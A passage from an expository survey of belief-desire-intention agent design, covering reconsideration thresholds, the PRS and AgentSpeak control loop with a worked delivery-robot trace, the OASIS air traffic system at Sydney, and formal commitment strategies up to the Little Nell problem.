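Here *dᵢ* is an option's score on feature *i*, where higher is better, and τ*ᵢ* is the threshold for that feature. Because each feature has its own threshold, the agent doesn't have to decide how many minutes are worth a dollar until it deliberates.

Suppose the robot Rosie can estimate, with little computation, what parts will cost and how long a job will take. In this illustrative example, the planned replacement uses a $120 tube and takes 40 minutes. Rosie reconsiders if an alternative would save more than $50 or more than 15 minutes. Turning up the contrast costs nothing and takes one minute. Repairing the old tube takes $30 in parts and 60 minutes. The spare tube is worth $100 and takes as long to install as the one Rosie brought.

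| Alternative | Saving on parts (threshold $50) | Saving on time (threshold 15 minutes) | Does Rosie reconsider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn up the contrast | $120 | 39 minutes | Yes |
| Repair the old tube | $90 | None (20 minutes slower) | Yes |
| Install the spare | $20 | None | No |

With these numbers, Rosie reconsiders in the same three scenarios as in the 1988 paper and makes the same three mistakes. Rosie considers a repair whether or not the tube is about to fail again, because the tube's age isn't one of the two features. Rosie also ignores the spare whether it is better or worse than the tube Rosie brought.

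Raising the threshold for parts to $100 would prevent both wasted deliberations about repairs, and Rosie would still notice the contrast. But Rosie would also ignore a lasting repair that saved $90 and ten minutes.

The rule also doesn't depend on how busy Rosie is, so it gives the same result on a quiet day as on one with important work waiting. Cariani mentions that an agent's threshold could vary with the time or the circumstances, but he doesn't develop the idea. Suppose the threshold for parts fell to $10 whenever Rosie had no other jobs. A $20 saving would then be enough for Rosie to examine the spare on a quiet day but not on a busy one. The robot would also examine some spares that turned out to be worse, but this would do little harm when no other jobs were waiting.

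Some agents don't have a list of features to compare. A neural network, for example, might give each option a single score without showing what went into it. Cariani suggests that such an agent could keep a second, rougher model of its preferences to estimate which features matter. The override would use the rough model, and deliberation would use the real scores. He takes the idea from explainable AI, where researchers sometimes build a simple model to approximate the behavior of an opaque one. Critics object that such approximations can be misleading. An inaccurate model could keep a better option from reaching deliberation, but the harm would be limited because the model could never make the agent choose a worse option in deliberation.

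### Options that the rule misses

If an option's advantage lies in a feature the agent can't assess quickly, the option stays filtered out. Suppose the tube Rosie brought may catch fire and the manufacturer has recalled it, but Rosie would have to search a database for several minutes to find the notice. The spare at the terminal is safe. The two tubes are similar in price and take equally long to install, so Rosie installs the dangerous one.

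Cariani accepts that features the agent doesn't know about will have no effect on the override, and he thinks they shouldn't, because otherwise agents would get bogged down in complex questions just to decide whether to reconsider. This defense is reasonable if the hidden differences are usually small, as they are between most spare tubes, but much weaker if they are occasionally disastrous. The designers could solve this particular problem by sending recall notices directly to Rosie and giving safety a very low threshold, but only if they anticipated the danger.

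Cariani also compares an option only with an intention that answers the same question. Repairing the tube and replacing it both answer the question of how to fix the display, so Rosie can compare them. If the agent has no intention that answers the question, the option stays filtered out. Cariani expects new questions to come up in ordinary deliberation as they become relevant.

This could cause trouble if Rosie were on its way to the terminal and noticed smoke coming from a storeroom. Investigating would make the robot late, so it conflicts with the plan, but it isn't another way to fix the display. It also wouldn't come up in ordinary deliberation, which in Cariani's formal version covers only options that help meet the preconditions of existing intentions.

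The 1988 design handles this case more easily because designers can list smoke as an override condition. Under Cariani's rule, designers could define the question more broadly, as what Rosie should do next, and count preventing damage as a feature. But a broader question gives the robot more options to compare with its current plan.

Cariani also adds features to handle cases that the rule would otherwise miss. Suppose that an agent wants to reach 100 points as soon as possible. It has 99 points and is on its way to a 5-point target when a 1-point target appears closer by. The new target is worth fewer points, and it may not be closer by enough to exceed the distance threshold. Cariani therefore makes reaching 100 points a separate feature. A designer could fix almost any missed case this way, but each new feature also gives bad options another chance to trigger an override. If a worthless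 option has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold on each feature, and the features are independent, it has about a 40% chance of exceeding at least one of ten thresholds.

A robot may deliberate about an option that beats its plan on some features, even if the option does badly on others. Rosie could take the display from the next terminal, which would cost nothing and take five minutes. This beats the planned replacement on both cost and time, so Rosie would stop to deliberate about it, even though it would leave the other terminal without a display.

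Higher thresholds would reduce these interruptions but lead to more missed opportunities. Cariani's rule lets designers adjust that trade-off, but they still have to find the right values for each task. His paper includes a worked example but no experiments, and he calls for simulations that compare the rule with its alternatives.

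## The control loop in working systems

The 1988 design names the parts of a planning program but leaves open what the program does from one moment to the next. Rao and Georgeff thought it too abstract to serve as a practical system. Their 1995 paper gives an interpreter, a short routine that the program repeats for as long as it runs. The interpreter works on the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, and on a queue of events. Some events come from outside, such as a new radar reading. Others come from the program's own work, such as a subgoal it has just reached. In slightly plainer wording, the interpreter looks like this:

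```
set up beliefs, desires, intentions and event queue
repeat
    options := possible responses to the queued events
    chosen  := deliberate(options)
    add chosen to the intentions
    perform one action, if an intention calls for one now
    add new outside events to the queue
    drop achieved desires and intentions
    drop impossible desires and intentions
end repeat
```

The first step turns events into options. Deliberation selects some of the options, and the next step adds them to the intentions. Rao and Georgeff require every addition to pass a compatibility test, so this step also filters options, as IRMA's filter does. The program then performs at most one small action before it checks for new events. At the end of each cycle, it drops desires it has satisfied and intentions it has carried out, along with any that it can no longer achieve.

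Each cycle contains little action, so the program detects changes soon after they happen, provided that every step is quick. The steps in this idealised version aren't quick, and Rao and Georgeff concede that it can't run. It assumes that the agent believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs, but no algorithm can determine what follows in every case. Even a theorem prover that usually found the answer might take unlimited time on a single step, while the aircraft kept moving.

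### Three simplifications

PRS and its successor dMARS run the same loop on much simpler data. They store beliefs only as plain facts about the present, such as "the lift is blocked". They can't store "either the lift or the ramp is blocked", or a general rule about what a blocked lift implies. This restriction lets them check a belief by looking it up.

Programmers write the plans in advance. Each plan has a trigger, which is the event it handles, and a precondition, which must hold before the agent can use the plan. The body of the plan lists actions and subgoals. To generate options, the agent only has to match events against triggers and check preconditions against stored facts, so it does not need to search through possible futures.

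In working systems, an intention is a stack of partly executed plans. When the program reaches a subgoal, it finds a plan for that subgoal and puts it on top of the stack. It works through the top plan, removes it, and goes back to the plan underneath, much as an ordinary program returns from a subroutine. An agent can have several stacks, one for each line of work, and can suspend some of them until a condition holds. The program doesn't choose a plan for a later subgoal until it reaches that subgoal, so its plans remain partial in the way Bratman described.

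### A delivery robot, cycle by cycle

Rao's language AgentSpeak(L) reduces this design to a few rules. *Jason* (Bordini and Hübner, 2007), the manual for the platform of that name, describes each cycle. The agent updates its beliefs from its sensors and queues an event for each change. It picks one event and collects the *relevant* plans, those whose trigger matches it. From these it keeps the *applicable* ones, whose precondition (called the context in AgentSpeak) follows from its beliefs, and adopts one of them. A plan for an external event starts a new stack, while a plan for a subgoal goes on top of the stack that produced the subgoal. Finally, the agent picks one stack and executes one step from it.

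Consider an invented robot that delivers parcels in an office building. It has four plans:

```
P1   +request(R) : true              <- load; !reach(R); hand_over.
P2   +!reach(R)  : not blocked(lift) <- ride_lift(R).
P3   +!reach(R)  : blocked(lift)     <- drive_ramp(R).
P4   +blocked(X) : true              <- report(X).
```

The trigger comes before the colon, the context between the colon and the arrow, and the body after the arrow. A plus sign means the agent has just acquired a belief or a goal, and an exclamation mark indicates a goal. R stands for any room and X for any obstacle. P1 means that when a parcel request arrives from a room, the robot should load the parcel, reach the room and hand the parcel over.

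Suppose room 12 has just requested a parcel, and the lift breaks down while the robot is loading the parcel. The robot handles events in order of arrival and gives each stack a turn. To keep the example short, every action finishes within its cycle, and the robot's beliefs cover only requests and obstacles.

| Cycle | Beliefs | Event queue at the start | Plan adopted | Step executed | Stacks at the end |
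|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | request(12) | +request(12) | P1 starts stack A | load | A: !reach(12); hand_over |
| 2 | request(12), blocked(lift) | +blocked(lift) | P4 starts stack B | !reach(12), which adds an event to the queue | A: !reach(12); hand_over (waiting for a plan). B: report(lift) |
| 3 | No change | +!reach(12) | P3 goes on top of stack A | report(lift) | A: drive_ramp(12), on top of !reach(12); hand_over. B is finished |
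| 4 | No change | Empty | None | drive_ramp(12) | A: hand_over |
| 5 | No change | Empty | None | hand_over | None |

The robot committed to the delivery in cycle 1 but didn't choose a route until cycle 3. If it had planned the whole trip at the start, it would have planned to take the lift. In cycle 3 both P2 and P3 were relevant, but the robot had learned about the lift in cycle 2, so only P3 was applicable and the robot needed no code for changing the route.

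An AgentSpeak agent checks a plan's context only when it adopts the plan. If P2 had several steps and the lift broke down after the first, the robot would still go on to the second. It would also report the fault, because P4 would start a new stack, but the report would not affect the trip.

The belief that room 12 made a request also remains after the delivery. A second request from the room would therefore not change the agent's beliefs, so no event would trigger P1. A careful programmer would end P1 with a step that deletes the belief. Mistakes like this are easier to find when the programmer can see the stores. Jason includes a "mind inspector" that displays an agent's beliefs and intentions after each cycle.

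### OASIS at Sydney airport

The air traffic system OASIS used the same machinery on a much larger problem. Ljungberg and Lucas (1992), in *The OASIS Air Traffic Management System*, say it was meant to support the Flow Director at Sydney airport, a controller who decided the landing order and told pilots to change speed, change path or circle. In good weather as many as 60 aircraft landed in an hour, but some combinations of runways could take only 12 an hour.

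OASIS gave every approaching aircraft its own agent, a separate reasoner with its own beliefs, goals and intentions. Five more agents each handled a task that concerned all the aircraft: computing the landing sequence, modelling the wind, checking that proposed instructions kept aircraft far enough apart, coordinating the other agents, and communicating with the Flow Director. The agents could exchange messages but couldn't read or alter each other's internal state, so if one aircraft's agent failed, the others kept running. By 1992 the system could handle a simulation of a realistic peak at Sydney, with 65 arrivals in three and a half hours. In 1995 Rao and Georgeff reported seventy or eighty agents running at once.

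The sequencer searched for the landing order with the least total delay. Ljungberg and Lucas give an example with three Boeing 737s that would land at 01:01, 01:02 and 01:03 if left alone, on a runway where landings must be three minutes apart. Keeping the first aircraft at 01:01 would push the others back to 01:04 and 01:07, for a total delay of six minutes. OASIS has the first aircraft speed up and land at 01:00, so the others can land at 01:03 and 01:06, which reduces the total delay to four minutes.

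With many aircraft, the search could take too long, so the sequencer used an *anytime* algorithm, which can stop whenever the system needs an answer and return the best sequence found so far. The sequencer added any unplaced aircraft to the end in first-come, first-served order. This shortened deliberation but sometimes produced a worse sequence.

Each aircraft's agent then worked out how to meet its landing time. In the example, the second aircraft had to lose one minute. Circling was too slow, since it normally takes at least four minutes. The agent offered the Flow Director a choice between a path 7.5 nautical miles longer and a descent at 280 knots instead of 300, and adopted whichever the Flow Director selected.

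The sequencer could keep its landing order when the wind changed because each aircraft's agent dealt with most of the disturbance. Suppose the second aircraft is flying at 280 knots and passes a radio beacon one minute late. Its agent instructs it to return to 300 knots, and it lands at 01:03 as planned. The agent requests a new landing time only if no change of speed or path can make up the delay, and then the third aircraft's landing time has to change as well.

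A PRS plan called "Verify Aircraft Progress" made the first of these checks. It ran when an aircraft reached a checkpoint. The plan subtracted the estimated time from the actual time and compared the difference with a stored limit, which served as an override threshold. If the difference was within the limit, the plan ended. Otherwise, it constructed a new plan for the aircraft.

*OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling)* describes the finished prototype, in which conventional software calculated the arrival times and a heuristic search found the sequence. The BDI loop controlled when these calculations ran and how long their results were kept. The prototype completed operational tests at Sydney in April 1995, by which time it could handle more than a hundred aircraft agents. Its developers planned a commercial version called HORIZON for late 1997. None of these accounts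 gives a figure for how much OASIS reduced delays, so the trial is better evidence that the architecture could keep up with live traffic than that it sequenced aircraft better than a conventional program would have.

Besides the space shuttle and telecommunications systems, engineers used PRS and dMARS to manage business processes and simulate air combat. The air combat system provides one of the few measured benefits. Its developers had first written the pilots' tactics as FORTRAN rules, and changing the tactics took two months. Rao and Georgeff report that after the developers replaced the rules with plans, a change took less than a day. They credit the high-level language, which let users express their knowledge in terms of mental attitudes without mastering low-level programming. Another advantage they list is that a programmer can add a plan for a special situation without editing the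 rest. Xu (2020), in *Extending BDI Agents with Robust Program Execution, Adaptive Plan Library*, cites an industry study that claims average productivity gains of 350 to 500 percent. Both findings concern how fast people can write and change the software, not whether the agents make better decisions.

### What happens to deliberation

In Bratman's theory, an agent that has two ways to reach an end weighs them against each other, but Jason's default code takes the first applicable plan. A comment in the code says that "normally there is no need to change this", although the Jason manual also says that any sophisticated agent will need its own selection functions. *Chapter 9. Plans* of the Jadex user guide describes a similar default, in which all plans have equal priority and the agent selects them in order of appearance.

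The order of the plans in the program can therefore determine what the agent does. Bordini and Hübner's manual has an example of a robot that collects garbage on Mars, with two plans for going to a location. The first applies when the robot is already there, and does nothing. The second always applies, and moves the robot one step closer before setting the same goal again. When the robot arrives, both plans apply, and it stops only because the plan that does nothing is listed first. If a programmer swapped them, the default code would keep choosing the one that moves the robot, and the robot would never finish.

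The architecture doesn't require such a crude choice. PRS allows *metalevel* plans, which are about the agent's own reasoning. The agent can use them to choose among applicable plans or to limit how long it spends thinking. Programmers can also weigh the options themselves when they write the plan library. The aircraft agents in OASIS could have met a landing time in many ways, including flying low at full speed, but their plans contained only the most fuel-efficient trajectories. Xu notes that, in general, the programmer solves the problem in her head and then writes down the solution as plans. Her choices may be good, but the agent has no record of the alternatives or her reasons for rejecting them, so it can't reconsider if fuel stops being the main concern.

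The step that drops achieved goals changes in a similar way. AgentSpeak removes a goal from the stack when its plan finishes, whether or not the goal has been achieved. Xu describes a later language, CAN (Conceptual Agent Notation), in which a goal can include a success condition and a failure condition. If the plan finishes and the success condition doesn't hold, the agent runs the plan again. It drops the goal if the failure condition becomes true.

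Plans that react to events may have no stated goal. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026) objects that the purpose of such a plan exists only in the designer's mind. The delivery robot's fourth plan, for example, reports a blocked lift, but nothing in the program records whether the aim is to get the lift repaired or to warn other robots. Georgeff had criticized conventional software for running subroutines without storing their purpose, and purely reactive plans reintroduce that problem in BDI programs. The 2026 paper proposes an extended plan that contains both an explicit goal and the reactions that serve it.

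### What the loop leaves out

The basic loop checks whether a plan is applicable now, but not whether its later steps will work or interfere with other intentions. Suppose room 15 requests a parcel in cycle 4, as the delivery robot is about to drive up the ramp. P1 applies to every request, so it starts another stack. The robot drives up to room 12, and in cycle 5 the loop runs the new stack, whose first step is to load a parcel. The robot attempts this in the corridor outside room 12, with the first parcel still on board. The idealised interpreter would have tested the two intentions for compatibility, but AgentSpeak leaves this to the programmer.

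One repair is to make P1 applicable only when the robot isn't busy, but then no plan applies to the second request when it arrives. Jason can discard the event and print a warning, put it back in the queue, or let the agent ask other agents for a suitable plan. The agent can't work out a new plan by itself, because an AgentSpeak agent has only the plans in its library.

The loop doesn't learn either. An agent that has taken a slow route a hundred times will take it again as long as that plan comes first. In the panel discussion by Georgeff and colleagues, the organizers criticized the whole model for this. Pollack replied that she saw nothing in Bratman's claim about intentions, or in the IRMA design, that made such agents inherently bad at learning. Milind Tambe, who worked on a rival architecture called Soar, pointed out that Soar already had a learning mechanism and seemed compatible with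 BDI designs. Their replies suggest that the basic loop lacks learning because nobody added it. Agiollo and Omicini cite later attempts to have agents learn from experience in which situations a plan applies.

### Adding a planner

Georgeff defended the plan library on the same grounds as intentions. He argued that an agent with limited time should store general plans for reuse instead of working out each one from first principles. Later designs mostly follow this approach and call a planner only when the library has no suitable plan.

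*A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching* (2016) describes an agent that is unsure what state the world is in and stores each plan with the intentions and beliefs it was made for. If no stored plan fits the present intentions and a similar set of beliefs, the agent computes a new one, executes it, and stores it. *Real-Time BDI Agents* (2022) applies this approach to a single subgoal. In its example, an agent's plan to collect and deliver a resource has two subgoals, but the agent has no applicable plan for the first. The planner supplies one, which the agent adds to its library. The paper's simulator can't yet do all of this, because it can call the planner only for a main goal.

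*Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) presents another way to generate plans, using a logic that describes what an agent can achieve regardless of what other agents do. Agiollo and Omicini also cite work in which a language model writes the missing plans.

A plan library that only grows will accumulate plans that no longer work. Xu gives the example of a plan for entering a room by turning a handle, which fails once someone replaces the handle with a button. Xu proposes removing plans that the agent rarely uses or that often fail, but only after checking what other plans the agent has for the same goal. A plan that fails fairly often may still be worth keeping if it is the only one.

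Xu also uses planning to coordinate intentions that the agent already has. The planner looks for an order of steps in which no intention undoes something that another one needs, and for steps that two intentions share, so that the agent can do them once. With such a planner, the delivery robot could load both parcels before leaving, drive up the ramp once, and hand them over one after the other.

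To find that order, the planner would need as input that loading works only in the mailroom and that the robot has space for two parcels. The four AgentSpeak plans include neither fact. They specify what the robot should do, but not what each action requires or changes, so someone would have to write those descriptions and keep them accurate. The search also takes time, during which the lift may start working again. Xu's rules therefore cover what an agent does when it has to suspend planning and resume it later.

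## Rules for keeping or dropping an intention

Suppose a parcel slides off the delivery robot on the ramp, and the robot finishes its remaining steps without it. Under AgentSpeak's rule, the robot drops its intention to deliver the parcel because its plan has finished. Under the rule in Rao and Georgeff's 1995 interpreter, it keeps that intention, provided it believes that the parcel hasn't been delivered but still can be.

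A *commitment strategy* is a rule for giving up an intention. Around 1990, logicians wrote several in symbols so they could prove what an agent following each one would do.

### The persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, don't treat intention as a basic state. They define it in terms of beliefs, goals and time, by way of what they call a *persistent goal*. In slightly simplified notation, an agent has a persistent goal that *p* when three conditions hold:

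```
P-GOAL(p)  =    GOAL(LATER p)
              ∧ BEL(¬p)
              ∧ BEFORE( BEL(p) ∨ BEL(□¬p),  ¬GOAL(LATER p) )
```

The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and □ means "from now on". LATER *p* means that *p* is false now but will become true. BEFORE(*a*, *b*) means that if *b* ever becomes true, *a* becomes true first.

A robot wants a parcel to be in room 12 later and believes that the parcel isn't there yet. The robot can give up this goal only after it comes to believe either that the parcel is there or that it never will be.

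The third condition concerns the agent's future, so nobody can verify it by inspecting the robot's memory at one moment. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, points out that the agent may also be unaware of the condition and therefore wrong about its own commitments. If the robot drops the delivery on a whim after five minutes, by definition it never had a persistent goal.

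Cohen and Levesque also allow a commitment to depend on a reason. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, write this relativised form as follows, where *q* is the reason and ◇ means "now or at some later time":

```
P-GOAL(p, q)  =    BEL(¬p)
                 ∧ GOAL(◇p)
                 ∧ UNTIL( BEL(p) ∨ BEL(□¬p) ∨ BEL(¬q),  GOAL(◇p) )
```

The agent now keeps the goal until it believes that *p* is true, that *p* will never be true, or that *q* is false. Often *q* is another of the agent's goals. The robot might be committed to loading a parcel only because it aims to deliver it. If it drops the goal of delivering the parcel, it can drop the goal of loading it too.

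An intention to do something is then a persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing one was about to do it. Requiring this belief rules out accidents. If the robot intends to sound its horn and bumps the switch while turning around, it hasn't carried out its intention, even though the horn sounded.

### Objections to the persistent goal

Singh (1991) argues in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality* that the definition makes intentions too hard to drop. In his example, Joe intends to go to Mars but then realises he doesn't want to suffer through the training. He has to keep the intention because he hasn't been to Mars and still believes he might go. Giving the intention a reason doesn't help, because Joe wanted to go so that the history books would mention him as a pioneer, and he still wants that.

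A designer could write "the training is bearable" into the reason, but would have to foresee every such discovery. Thomason (2016), in *The Little Nell Problem*, lists seven grounds for dropping an intention:

- The agent has achieved the goal.
- The goal is impossible.
- A new opportunity makes another goal preferable.
- The agent no longer has a reason to want the goal.
- Achieving it would mean sacrificing something more important.
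- A belief that the intention depended on has turned out to be doubtful.
- The goal will come about anyway.

An agent with a basic persistent goal drops it only when it believes the goal has been achieved or is impossible. Thomason thinks this may be enough for robots that take their goals from commands, but not for agents that form their own. Levesque and his co-authors concede in a footnote that it would be better to give the agent a changing set of priorities and let it drop a goal that conflicts with a more important one.

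Singh also objects to the rationale behind the rule. A goal that the agent has achieved, or can never achieve, is no longer worth pursuing, so Cohen and Levesque's conditions look like special cases of the maxim "intend something as long as it is useful to do so". But an agent that followed this maxim would have to work out at every moment whether each intention was still useful, and then it would have no need for intentions. This is a good objection to the maxim, but it is weaker against the rule, because checking for two beliefs can take far less computation than calculating what an intention is worth. A designer can adopt the check without adopting the calculation that justifies it.

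Singh prefers to measure commitment by the effort an agent is willing to spend. Someone committed to being at the airport by six will walk to a better corner if no taxi comes, rent a car, or ask a friend for a ride, but won't go as far as hijacking a bus. The agent sets the level of effort when it adopts the intention, based on how useful it expects the intention to be. It reconsiders only after spending well over that amount or running out of easy and safe methods. If the delivery robot allotted 20 minutes to a parcel, it wouldn't have to reconsider the trip at each corner. But if the robot relied on the budget alone, it could spend another 19 minutes on a delivery that someone had cancelled after the first minute.

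Another, more technical objection is that an agent can't have a persistent goal that it believes it has already achieved, so it can't intend to repeat what it has just done. Creel imagines an agent that jumps for a ledge, misses, and wants to jump again. Its goal would be to have just jumped, which it believes it has already done. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, a later paper by Creel, Menzel and Ioerger with the same title as Creel's thesis, solves this by tying each intended action to a result. A lumberjack, for example, intends each stroke to cut deeper than the last, so the intended result is different each time.

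The other problem arises when an agent has several intentions at once. Before carrying out an intention, the agent has to believe that it is about to perform the entire sequence of actions, so it must already know how the steps of its different plans will fit together. Creel and colleagues therefore distinguish a weak intention, which is a commitment to achieve something oneself, from a strong one, which adds a plan that the agent believes will work now. On Friday, Bratman had only a weak intention to get to the airport on Sunday, because he hadn't yet chosen between the cab and the bus.

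### Branching futures

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat intention as a basic state alongside belief and goal, and put the rules of commitment in separate axioms so that a designer can replace one rule with another. Under this approach, a robot that abandons a delivery for no reason did have an intention to deliver, but broke a commitment rule by giving it up.

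In this model, a possible world is a *time tree*, with one past and many possible futures. Where the tree branches, the agent has a choice. If the agent is unsure what the world is like, it has several trees. Each chance outcome, which was a branch in the decision tree described earlier, now gets its own tree.

A statement about the future is *optional* if it holds on at least one path from the present, and *inevitable* if it holds on all of them. In Rao and Georgeff's examples, it is optional that John will eventually visit London and inevitable that the world will eventually end. They also mark whether each action succeeds or fails, because a successful bank robbery, a failed one, and no attempt at all leave the world in different states.

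At any moment, an agent has three sets of these worlds:

- *Belief worlds* are the ones that it thinks might be real.
- *Goal worlds* contain the futures that it wants.
- *Intention worlds* contain the futures that it has committed itself to trying to bring about.

The agent believes a statement if the statement is true in all of its belief worlds. Goals and intentions are defined the same way, using goal worlds and intention worlds. Every belief world must have at least one goal world that is a pruned copy of it, with the same facts but possibly fewer branches, and every goal world must have an intention world that is a pruned copy of it. An agent can therefore have a goal only if it believes that it could achieve it by making the right choices, though it doesn't have to believe that it will.

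### The filling and the pain

A woman can intend to have a tooth filled, and be certain that fillings always hurt, without intending to be in pain. The distinction between intending an outcome and expecting it matters in Bratman's theory because people look for means to what they intend and rule out options that conflict with it. If she intended the pain, she would have to refuse an anaesthetic, and if the dentist turned out to be gentle, she would have to find another way to cause the pain.

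Cohen and Levesque's theory has trouble with a patient who intends to get a filling and believes that fillings hurt. Their worlds are single timelines, and every goal world must be one of the agent's belief worlds. The patient gets a filling in all her goal worlds, and every timeline she believes possible that contains a filling also contains pain, so the pain is one of her goals. She also has the goal that the earth be round, because she believes that it is. Cohen and Levesque argue that she doesn't intend the pain because it isn't a persistent goal. If she stopped believing that fillings hurt, she could drop the goal of pain and keep the goal of getting a filling. Rao and Georgeff reply that this doesn't help with someone who will always believe that fillings hurt.

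In their own model, every belief world needs a goal world that is a pruned copy of it, but the agent can have other goal worlds too. The woman's worlds might look like this:

| World | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Belief world | One branch with a filling and pain, another with no filling |
| First goal world, a pruned copy of the belief world | A filling and pain |
| Second goal world, not a copy of any belief world | A filling and no pain |

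The filling is a goal because it happens in both goal worlds, but the pain is not, because it happens in only one. Pruning a copy of each goal world gives her two intention worlds, and by the same reasoning she intends the filling but not the pain. She still believes the filling will hurt, so she can decide to bring a strong painkiller.

The solution depends on the second goal world, which she is certain isn't real. Rao and Georgeff's rules allow this world but don't require it, and without it she would intend the pain. So Rao and Georgeff have shown that someone can consistently intend the filling alone, but they haven't explained what makes the pain a side effect. Programs such as PRS avoid the difficulty by storing intentions as separate items, so "get the tooth filled" is on the stack without "be in pain". But leaving a side effect out of an agent's intentions doesn't make the agent try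 to prevent it, so deliberation has to count the pain as a disadvantage.

### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

Rao and Georgeff give three axioms of commitment. In these axioms, φ is what the agent wants to bring about, and I stands for INTEND(inevitable ◇φ), the intention that φ come true on every path. An arrow means "if … then". *A* U *B* means that *A* stays true until *B* becomes true, or forever if *B* never does.

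```
Blind:          I → inevitable( I U BEL(φ) )
Single-minded:  I → inevitable( I U [BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ)] )
Open-minded:    I → inevitable( I U [BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ)] )
```

A blindly committed agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops the intention if it no longer believes success is possible. An open-minded agent keeps the intention until it believes it has succeeded or success is no longer one of its goals.

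Suppose the delivery robot intends to get a parcel to room 12 today. The lift fails, and the robot changes its beliefs about the route, but the ramp is still open. All three kinds of robot keep the intention. What happens next depends on whether the robot stops believing it can deliver the parcel or loses the goal of delivering it.

| What changes | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
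| The ramp closes for the day too, so the robot no longer believes it can deliver the parcel | Keeps the intention | Drops it | Drops it |
| The ramp stays open, but the recipient cancels and the robot gives up the goal | Keeps the intention | Keeps the intention | Drops it |

The open-minded robot drops the intention in the first case because an agent can't have a goal that it believes is impossible. In the second case, only the open-minded robot responds to the person who asked for the parcel. OASIS's sequencer was closer to single-minded, because it kept its landing order as long as it believed the aircraft could still meet their times.

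The table follows the plain meaning of the three strategies, but two of its entries conflict with the rest of the logic. In Rao and Georgeff's model, an agent that intends something must also have it as a goal and believe that it is possible. A blind robot that keeps its intention must therefore keep believing that it can deliver the parcel, even when the lift and the ramp are both closed. Similarly, a single-minded robot can't give up the goal while it believes that delivery is possible. A designer who wants the behavior in the table has to relax the links between intentions, goals and beliefs.

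Under Rao and Georgeff's open-minded commitment, an agent keeps an intention as long as it keeps the corresponding goal, but the axiom doesn't specify when the agent should give up a goal. A robot that reviewed its goals every second could satisfy this axiom and still never finish anything.

Rao and Georgeff suggest a mixture, in which the agent is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. Such a robot would abandon the trip if the recipient cancelled, but once it had chosen the ramp, it would stay on the ramp even if someone repaired the lift.

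### Whether commitment leads to success

Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe that it has succeeded:

INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable ◇BEL(φ)

The proof takes two steps. By the axiom of blind commitment, the agent either keeps the intention forever or comes to believe φ. A further axiom, *no infinite deferral*, rules out the first possibility because every intention must end at some point:

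INTEND(φ) → inevitable ◇¬INTEND(φ)

So the agent comes to believe φ. Under one axiom of the logic, an agent attempts any basic action it intends. Rao and Georgeff point out that the theorem doesn't use this axiom, and that the result therefore holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions.

A robot locked in the mailroom for good, with a parcel that nobody else will deliver, can keep its intention forever, which violates the assumption of no infinite deferral. It can give up the intention, which violates blind commitment. Or it can come to believe, falsely, that it has delivered the parcel. The theorem guarantees this third outcome only because its assumptions rule out the first two.

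Rao and Georgeff add an axiom of true beliefs, BEL(φ) → φ, so that an agent that believes it will succeed does succeed. They admit that real agents would find this axiom hard to satisfy because it covers beliefs about the future. A weaker version, limited to beliefs about the present or about basic actions, is enough. But if the locked-in robot can't be wrong about where the parcel is, it can't satisfy all the axioms, so the logic implies that no such robot exists. This is a problem because assumptions about a robot's mind shouldn't determine whether a door will open.

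The theorem needs another premise for single-minded and open-minded agents. Until it believes it has succeeded, a single-minded agent must keep believing that success is possible, and an open-minded agent must keep success as a goal. As Rao and Georgeff say, the agent can't control whether this premise holds.

Cohen and Levesque had proved a similar theorem. If an agent has a persistent goal, is never wrong when it believes it has achieved the goal, and doesn't come to believe the goal is impossible before dropping it, then the goal comes true. Creel quotes Singh's counterexample, in which Singh's goal is for Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, to be on top of Mount Everest. Singh can meet all the conditions without doing anything to achieve the goal. The theorem then implies that Kohl will reach the summit, even if Kohl doesn't try to and doesn't know about the goal.

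Rao and Georgeff try to restore the role of action with another theorem. Under this theorem, a single-minded agent will eventually believe that it has succeeded if it does only what it intends and its actions turn out as it expected, so that it keeps believing success is possible. However, the proof relies on the earlier theorem and therefore on the assumption of no infinite deferral. A robot that deliberately drove in circles while believing it could still deliver the parcel would meet the conditions.

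These theorems don't require that the agent be able to do what it intends. *Combining Intentions and Know-How* argues that persistence can't make up for a lack of ability, and instead proves that an agent will succeed if it intends something, knows how to achieve it and acts on that knowledge. Someone who intends to swim across a river may fail if she walks away from the bank, or if the only way she knows to cross is by a bridge. But knowing how, in this strict sense, means having a method that can't fail. Nobody knows how to drive to work by that standard, because the car might break down, so the theorem is useful only for normal conditions.

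Creel and colleagues keep more of Cohen and Levesque's theory. They add the assumption that a committed agent doesn't procrastinate forever and eventually has a plan it believes will work right away. This rules out success without trying, if the agent is right about its plan.

### The Little Nell problem

In 1982 the computer scientist Drew McDermott described an agent that fails because it is too confident in its own plans. In the story, which Thomason retells, Little Nell is tied to the railroad tracks and a train is coming. Dudley Doright has time to reach and untie her, so he forms the intention to do it. Since he is confident that he does what he intends, he now believes that Nell will be rescued. When he then reviews his plans, he sees no point in intending something that will happen anyway, so he drops the intention, and the train kills Nell.

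Each step looks reasonable on its own. If Alex intends to buy beer for the weekend and then learns that a friend is bringing some, he should drop the intention because his goal will be achieved without him. People also need to believe they will carry out their intentions. Someone who intends to spend August in London has to count on being there to plan an evening at the Globe Theatre and to rule out a night at the San Francisco opera.

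McDermott saw that Dudley should conclude that Nell will die *unless* he saves her. But he considered "unless" too hard to express in his logic and left the problem unsolved.

Andrew Haas proposed in 1985 that Dudley's reason for acting is that Nell *might* die, which remains true after he decides to save her. Thomason objects that mere possibilities give people far too many reasons to act. On Haas's account, an investor would have reason both to buy and to sell a stock, because its price might rise or fall. Alex would also have to keep his plan to buy beer, because his friend might forget.

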